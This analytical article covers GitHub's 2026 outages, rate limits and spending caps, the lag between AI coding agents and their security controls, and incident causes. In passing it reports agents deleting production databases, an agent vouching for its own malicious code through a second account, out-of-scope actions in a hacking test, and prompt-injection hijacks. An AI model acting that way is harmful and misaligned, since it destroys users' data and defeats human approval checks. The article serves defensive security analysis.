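Traffic through one of GitHub's data centres reached a new peak on 17 August. A helper program that manages a service's network connections reached its limit and didn't scale up. Requests backed up, and several load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming traffic, ran out of network capacity. The shared path for checking logins ran through these load balancers, so the failure spread to pull requests, issues, Actions, Copilot and the APIs.

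Engineers restored most services after about three hours, but a retry bug delayed Copilot's recovery. Main Branch, a newsletter, reports that the bug was in VS Code, which sent many more requests each time a request for a Copilot token failed. Traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. It recovered at 21:02 UTC, nearly four and a half hours after the other services.

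Fedorov described this outage and the one on 6 August as capacity failures and said neither came from a code or configuration change. That is right about the trigger on 17 August, which was growth, but it is a little generous to GitHub. Bad retry behaviour accounted for more than half the outage's length, and the retry bug was in software made by GitHub's parent company, Microsoft. GitHub has since begun applying consistent retry limits and budgets between its services.

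### Why availability figures differ

An outside tracker, the self-described "missing GitHub status page", put GitHub's availability at about 90% ("one nine") in the spring. That means some problem or slowdown around 10% of the time, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *Does GitHub still merit “top git platform for AI-native development” status?* (2026). GitHub's figures for individual incidents look far milder. For example, an average of 0.46% of requests failed during an incident on 4 May that lasted just over an hour.

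Most of the difference arises because the tracker counts any time when part of GitHub has a problem, whereas an error rate measures the share of requests that fail. On 23 April, name lookup failures lasted 87 minutes and affected 5% to 7% of traffic. The tracker's method counts all 87 minutes as downtime, but the failed requests were equivalent to about five minutes of full outage.

The incident durations in GitHub's own reports add up to a total much closer to the tracker's. The ten incidents in the April report lasted about 44 hours in total, or 6% of the month. The five in August lasted about 33 hours, or 4.5%. The tracker probably also includes smaller problems that the monthly reports omit.

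The length of incidents is more informative than their number. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists two incidents for September, and its October edition lists eight, but one long failure of GitHub Actions can matter more than several short failures elsewhere. Complaint counts are also a poor guide to an outage's size. The complaints site Downdetector showed nearly 3,000 reports at one point on 17 August, while GitHub has 225 million users (ITPro, *The GitHub outage explained*).

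The tracker's figure is too pessimistic for a developer who only wants to push code, because a broken project board doesn't prevent that. The figure is more realistic for an agent in a pipeline, which may need Git, Actions, the API and a language model to work at the same time. If each service were available 99.5% of the time and failed independently, all four would be available about 98% of the time.

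### Load beyond GitHub

Figures for agent load on other platforms are scarce. Package registries count downloads, but a download by an agent usually looks like any other. Datadog offers a partial comparison. It built a mirror of its code so its build pipelines wouldn't have to fetch everything from its main Git servers. Traffic to the mirror has grown 20-fold since launch, to more than 100 million requests a week, while the typical response time has stayed around 40 milliseconds. Processor use for fetching code on the main servers fell to between a third and a quarter of its earlier level.

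This growth shows that much of the load from automation consists of repeated reads, which a company can serve cheaply from a nearby copy. Writes are harder to handle this way because every copy has to record the same result. The growth doesn't measure agent traffic, though, since some of it may come from moving existing pipelines onto the mirror.

### Rate limits and quotas

A rate limit caps how fast a client can make requests. In a common design, each client has a bucket that holds, say, 100 tokens and refills at ten a second. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. This allows short bursts but holds the long-run average to ten requests a second. That is still 864,000 a day, so hosts also use quotas, which cap a total, such as jobs per month or agents running at once.

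The hard part of rate limiting is deciding whom to count. In the April scraping, a limit per address did little because the traffic came from so many addresses. At 60 requests an hour each, 600,000 addresses could make 36 million requests an hour. Counting by account is more effective, but it doesn't cover anonymous visitors. GitHub responded partly by adding controls that restrict anonymous traffic to protect registered users.

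A limit that covers too many clients causes the opposite problem. On 9 April, a bug made GitHub apply one installation's rate limit to every user of its Copilot coding agent. The bug delayed about 84% of requests for new sessions, and waits that were normally under a minute reached 54 minutes.

With per-task identities, a host could give each run its own quota and stop one agent without affecting the developer's other work. The host should also cap the developer's total usage, because an agent that can start sub-agents could otherwise get a new quota for each one.

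### Spending caps

Rate limits protect the service, so customers need spending caps to protect themselves. These caps matter more now that vendors increasingly charge by use. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub's Enterprise customers can now use Copilot without a subscription and pay for the AI credits they consume. Under this kind of pricing, an agent stuck in a loop overnight keeps adding to the bill.

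Resending the whole conversation with every model call also makes long runs disproportionately expensive. Suppose each call adds 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the model costs $3 per million tokens of input. A run of 200 calls would cost about $75 and one of 400 calls about $300, so doubling the length quadruples the cost. Discounts for repeated text reduce these amounts considerably, but a cap on the number of runs is still a poor guide to the final bill.

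GitHub included budget controls in the full release of Agentic Workflows in October, which puts those controls at step 4 or higher on the readiness scale. AWS's Bedrock Gateway sets limits in dollars. A finance department can understand dollars more easily than tokens or credits, and a dollar limit keeps its meaning when a customer switches to a more expensive model.

To hold against a hijacked agent, a spending cap has to be enforced outside the agent's reach. A proxy or gateway that handles every model request is a good place to do this, because it can refuse the next request once the money runs out. It should set aside the likely cost before each call. If it only adds up the cost afterwards, 20 agents making $2 calls at the same moment could overshoot the cap by up to $40. A gateway also can't limit spending that doesn't pass through it, such as an agent renting 50 cloud servers, so the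 cloud account needs its own quota.

If strangers can trigger an agent, they can use up its spending cap and block other users. Suppose a project's agent sorts public issues at a cost of $2 each. Without a cap, somebody who posts 5,000 issues could cost the project $10,000. A cap of $50 a day limits the loss, but 25 junk issues would use up the day's budget, and the agent would sort no more issues until the next day. A separate allowance for each account would help, but an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

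The safest way to enforce a cap on an agent is probably to warn early, refuse new tasks near the cap, and keep a small reserve so that a running task can finish or undo its changes. An emailed warning alone is nearly useless when nobody is awake to read it. A hard stop enforces the cap, but it could interrupt an agent halfway through moving a database.

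## How far controls trail adoption

Within four months, GitHub tripled its target for expanding capacity, but customers who want to block outbound connections from its hosted runners have been waiting since 2023. Other controls arrived faster, and a few agents had their main protections from the start.

### Release dates

A rough measure of the lag is the time between a vendor's first public preview or release of an agent and its first preview or release of a matching control.

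| Agent | First offered | Matching control | First offered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex command line | April 2025 | Sandbox | April 2025 | None |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | Sandbox | October 2025 | 8 months |
| Copilot command line | September 2025 | Sandbox | June 2026 | 9 months |
| Copilot cloud agent | May 2025 | Signed commits | April 2026 | 11 months |
| Copilot cloud agent | May 2025 | Stream of prompts and tool calls | July 2026 | 14 months |
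| AWS AgentCore | July 2025 | Rules on tool calls | December 2025 | 5 months |
| Replit's agent | September 2024 | Separate production database | July 2025 | 10 months |
| Chrome's agent | January 2026 | Limits on origins | January 2026 | None |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | June 2026 | Firewall and staged writes | June 2026 | None |

Where the control came later, the lag ranged from five to 14 months. Because these are prominent products rather than a random sample, an average would mean little. Such delays matter because agent use is growing quickly. If use grew at the recent rate of agents' pull requests on GitHub, it would increase roughly 15-fold during a nine-month lag.

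Chrome's agent and Agentic Workflows both arrived after researchers had publicly hijacked earlier products, so their designers knew what to defend against. (RSS Parrot's *actions Archives*, a repost of GitHub's feed, dates the workflows' public preview to 11 June.) But Codex had a sandbox in its first version, 14 months before Copilot's command line got one. Both sandboxes use operating-system features that already existed, so technology doesn't explain the gap.

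The dates also make the vendors look slightly faster than they were, because a control's first release is rarely its final form. Claude Code's and Copilot's sandboxes are still off by default. Only around September did administrators gain central control over Copilot's sandbox in JetBrains' code editors, which many companies use for their server software, according to *GitHub Puts Guardrails on Copilot's Sandbox Inside JetBrains IDEs* (Smith, 2026).

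### Readiness by host

The readiness scale has five levels: 1 (absent), 2 (built by the customer), 3 (preview), 4 (available but optional) and 5 (on by default). The table gives a range where products on the same host, or parts of the same control, are at different levels.

| Host | Isolation | Egress | Identity | Provenance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or desktop | 4–5 | 4–5 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2 |
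| Cloud platform | 2–5 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 2 | 2–5 |
| Ordinary GitHub workflow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2–5 |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Browser (Chrome) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cloud platforms have the widest ranges because a customer can either use a managed agent service or rent a bare server. AWS runs each AgentCore session in its own microVM, whereas a company that installs an agent on a rented server has to set up the isolation itself. Recovery varies because platforms differ in what they protect by default. Railway now delays every deletion automatically, but on most platforms customers still have to put their backups beyond an agent's reach.

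Both GitHub rows describe the same company's runners, but a team gets the higher grades only if it writes its automation as an Agentic Workflow and keeps the defaults. Identity is low in both rows because the built-in token doesn't name the agent or the person it acts for, though it does expire with the job, as a per-task identity should. GitHub's recovery grades mostly reflect Git, which keeps earlier versions of the code. They don't cover leaks, which nobody can reverse.

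Identity and provenance controls generally lag behind isolation and egress controls. One likely reason is that a vendor can build a sandbox for one product on one machine without outside help, whereas an agent's identity is useful only if the services it contacts recognize it. Provenance records have a similar problem because an investigator may need to join logs from several companies. Much of vendors' work on provenance is also unfinished. GitHub's stream of Copilot sessions has been in preview since 2 July. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* describes a comparable feed with 11 types of event, including session starts, text sent to the model and tool calls.

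A grade of 5 doesn't mean a control is strong. Chrome limits its agent to certain sites by default, but a model selects the sites.

### GitHub's roadmap against delivery

Few vendors publish target dates for security features, so GitHub is easier to check than companies that promised nothing. GitHub's roadmap of 26 March 2026 gave its targets in months, which translate into the following deadlines:

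| Control | Stage | Deadline | Arrived | Result by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution protections | Preview | 26 September | 18 June | 100 days early |
| Execution protections | General availability | 26 September | 17 September | 9 days early |
| Lockfiles | Preview | 26 September | 14 October | 18 days late |
| Lockfiles | General availability | 26 September | 28 October | 32 days late |
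| Scoped secrets | Preview and general availability | 26 September | No sign of release | 70 days late |
| Actions Data Stream | Preview | 26 September | No sign of release | 70 days late |
| Actions Data Stream | General availability | 26 December | No sign of release | Not yet due |
| Egress firewall | Public preview | 26 December | Technical preview, logging only | Not yet due |

Execution protections, the central rules on who and what may start a workflow, are the clear success. Before them, anyone who could write to a repository could also trigger its workflows. In June, GitHub (2026) separated the two permissions, so a contributor can now have write access without being able to run workflows. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) explains that the full release added rules for individual workflow files. A team can now restrict its deployment workflow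 to a few people and leave its tests open to every contributor. Only Enterprise Cloud customers can try a rule before enforcing it.

GitHub missed its deadline for lockfiles by a few weeks, a minor delay for a feature that had to fit into millions of existing workflows. Teams can adopt lockfiles one workflow at a time. The preview lasted only two weeks before the full release, so most customers had little time to test the feature.

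GitHub also postponed its plan to block the risky `pull_request_target` trigger by default in public repositories, moving the start date from 2 November to 2 December, according to its *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). In November, the rule only issued warnings, except during two scheduled two-hour trials. Maintainers can still allow the trigger, and the rule doesn't apply to private repositories.

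The controls GitHub has delivered restrict what can start a job and which reviewed code it runs. The outstanding ones would limit a job's credentials, record what it did and restrict its connections. These are the protections a team needs once an agent has gone wrong. GitHub may have given some customers scoped secrets and the data stream without a public notice, but it normally announces such previews.

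The egress firewall has no public preview yet, but a technical preview already logs all outbound traffic from workflow runs, according to GitHub. GitHub leaves blocking to "future work", so the log could help a company discover that an agent had sent its code to an unfamiliar server, but not prevent it.

This is GitHub's second attempt at outbound control. The first began on 6 September 2023, when GitHub opened a public roadmap entry, *Actions* (2023), for a list of approved domains and addresses that would apply to a whole group of hosted runners. GitHub scheduled a preview for the last quarter of 2023, then moved the work to the second quarter of 2024 and later to an undated "Future" column. It closed the entry as not planned on 20 November 2024. Two weeks later, a GitHub employee explained that other features had priority and that the entry would stay off the roadmap until the company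 was more confident of a delivery date.

If GitHub meets its December deadline, the public preview will arrive more than three years after that first entry. Coding agents were not yet common in build pipelines in 2023, so GitHub can't have been reacting to them. Ordinary credential theft created the need, and agents have made the existing gap more serious.

### Surveys of agent use and controls

Surveys suggest that many companies use agents without controls to match, but most of those that ask about controls come from businesses that sell them. Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for its *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. About 81% of technical teams had moved beyond planning with agents, but only about 14% of respondents said that all their agents had gone live with full approval from security and IT staff. About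 22% treated agents as having their own identities.

The wording may make this gap look wider than it is. "Beyond planning" combines teams still testing with teams in production, and a test may not need full approval. A company that approved nine of its ten agents would also fall outside the 14%.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which was sponsored by Strata, a seller of identity software. Only 18% were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents, and 28% said they could trace an agent's actions back to a person in every environment. The question about tracing is more useful because it concerns what a company can do. Confidence depends partly on temperament, and a questionnaire full of risks may have lowered it.

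*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a noncommercial academic study, examined 30 prominent agents and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Those developers may still have run tests, so the index measures openness better than protection. No official survey appears to have asked a representative sample of companies both whether they run agents and which controls they apply.

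Some companies are holding agents back because they don't trust the controls. In *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (Faye, 2026), the presenter Rebecca Knight says many companies are stuck in pilot mode, largely because they fear leaking data. Her colleague John Furrier expects AWS's Greenlight service to "open the floodgates" if it works as promised. Neither gives figures, and their employer was a paid media partner of the AWS event. But if they are right, better controls will also increase adoption, and the companies running agents today are disproportionately the less cautious ones.

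### Using incidents as evidence

Published incidents can show which control was missing in a particular case, but they are poor evidence of how often agents cause harm. Security companies such as Noma and Invariant Labs publish attacks on repositories they set up themselves, and they benefit from the attention. Victims may keep quiet, or may never find out if an attacker steals data through an agent's ordinary permissions.

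No one has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, either. If one in a million of the pull requests that agents drafted on GitHub in September 2026 had caused serious harm, there would have been 110 cases that month, far more than the well-documented cases from the whole year. Either serious harm is rarer than that or most of it goes unreported, and we can't tell which from the public record.

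Tests have measured how often agents go out of scope, but under unusual conditions. Agents did so in about 8% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, which is weak evidence of how often an agent fixing bugs would.

### Missing controls

One argument for blaming the platforms for these incidents is that customers can't switch on a control that doesn't exist. Comet had no origin limits when Brave's researchers hijacked it, and Railway's API erased PocketOS's database immediately. GitHub Next had designed a rule that would have blocked the leak in GitLost, but wasn't yet enforcing it.

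Cline is perhaps the best example. Its attacker reached the release workflow through a shared build cache, and four months later, in June 2026, GitHub restricted less trusted workflows from changing shared caches. Houwing recounts that Adnan Khan demonstrated in 2024 how a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could poison the cache, and that attackers used the technique against Ultralytics that December. GitHub's new default would probably have made the Cline attack much harder, but it came about two years after Khan's demonstration.

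This explanation is weaker for large companies, because many of the controls that seem to be missing exist but are hard to set up. GitHub's customers can already put its runners behind their own Azure firewall, and Depot's *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners* describes a simpler substitute that takes a few entries on a settings page. A lack of tools hardly explains the December outage involving Amazon's Kiro agent, since Amazon's engineers misconfigured a permission system that the company itself sells.

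Missing controls matter most for small projects and ordinary consumers, who have nobody to build what the vendor left out. A person using a browser, for example, can't add a security barrier between two tabs.

### Misconfigured controls

The case for blaming configuration is strong, because in many incidents an existing setting would have prevented or reduced the damage. GitLost required an overly broad token, Cline's issue-sorting agent could run shell commands, and Anthropic's security tests had an unintended internet connection. Binance has tentatively linked its theft to excessive access for AI tools.

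LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) likewise attributes the growing number of attacks on GitHub's pipelines to configuration faults. It warns that GitHub's new tools will work only if the whole ecosystem adopts them. On this view, adding optional controls achieves little, because the customers who most need them are the least likely to turn them on.

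But vendors choose the settings that customers start with. When GitHub launched Actions, every workflow received a token that could read and write nearly everything in its repository. GitHub was slow to change this, according to Houwing. In 2022, it added a setting to stop workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval enabled so as not to break existing automation. In February 2023, it made the token read-only by default, but only for new organizations and repositories. An organization that joined in 2021 and never changed the setting may still be giving its workflows the read-write token.

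Calling that the customer's misconfiguration is a stretch, because the customer may never have made a decision and may have added an agent years later without knowing which permissions it would inherit. GitHub's caution was understandable, since a sudden change could have broken many working pipelines, but it left the oldest and often largest projects with the weakest settings.

GitHub now seems to accept that optional controls are not enough. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that many of the changes GitHub shipped between March and July altered defaults instead of adding options. The new defaults protect maintainers who never read the announcement. The standard action for downloading source code now blocks a stranger's code in the most commonly exploited situations, unless the workflow's author overrides it. Dependabot,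 which proposes updates to outside packages, waits three days before suggesting a new version but still proposes security fixes immediately.

Most misconfigurations therefore also involve a poor default. GitLost is a partial exception, because somebody had to create the broad token deliberately.

### Models that confuse data with instructions

Another explanation is that the weakness lies in the model, so infrastructure can only limit the damage. David C took a similar position for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Every model in the large public competition was vulnerable to some attacks, and even a perfectly configured host has to give an agent the permissions its job requires. For example, OpenAI's Atlas could send the resignation letter because its task required permission to send email.

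However, prompt injection explains only some of the incidents. Models followed hostile text in GitLost and in the attacks on Cline, Comet and Atlas, but no attacker was involved when agents deleted data at Replit and PocketOS, when Kiro took down an AWS service, or when Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly could have deleted PocketOS's database, because the agent that deleted it was trying to complete its user's task and guessed wrong. The posts in the Radware campaign exploited ordinary shells instead of language models.

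The damage varied so much because of differences in infrastructure and procedures. PocketOS recovered its data because Railway kept offsite copies, while the agent in the UK institute's test stayed active for about three days because nobody was watching the records. The broader argument that models are unreliable fits nearly every case, but it doesn't explain this variation.

Security infrastructure for people also works mostly by limiting damage. In October 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models as an insider risk. An insider is somebody with legitimate access who might make a mistake, turn hostile or fall under an outsider's control. Companies limit what each employee can reach, require a second person for dangerous steps and keep the ability to cut off access, without trying to predict which employee will cause a problem. Nadella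 wants an authorized person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

The comparison is useful because it treats occasional model failure as a given and focuses on the consequences. It also shows where existing procedures fall short. Employees know they could be fired or jailed for theft, but an agent has no comparable reason to hold back. A second approval is a safeguard only if the two approvers are independent, and in the UK institute's test a Mythos 5 agent used a second account to vouch for its own malicious code. A human insider also works slowly enough for colleagues to notice, whereas PocketOS's agent needed nine seconds. A stop button would have been useless there unless something had first delayed the deletion.

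Better models would still reduce the number of failures, and vendors have made real progress on prompt injection. But the people who build infrastructure have to assume some failures, much as a bank assumes that criminals already have a few of its customers' passwords.

### Government guidance

David C, writing for the NCSC, accepts that some risk will remain after every safeguard. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. At many companies, an agent that reads public issues, holds a token for private code and can publish comments would fail this test.

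In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for agents, telling organizations to limit each agent's tools, data and autonomy before deploying it, and to require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. In the spring, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise starting with low-risk tasks, avoiding broad access to sensitive systems and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

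The incidents support this guidance. Replit's agent didn't need access to a live database during a freeze, and a reversible API would have saved PocketOS a weekend of work. But the guidance mainly assigns the work to the organization that deploys the agent. A large bank can follow it with its own engineers, while a volunteer who maintains an open-source library can start with low-risk tasks but can't add an outbound firewall to GitHub's runners.

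Standards could shift some of that work to vendors, especially for identity, where a company's own efforts depend on what other services accept. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. By then, AWS had been selling agent identities for four months. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so vendors will adopt them only if customers ask for them or if an incident makes keeping the old defaults embarrassing.
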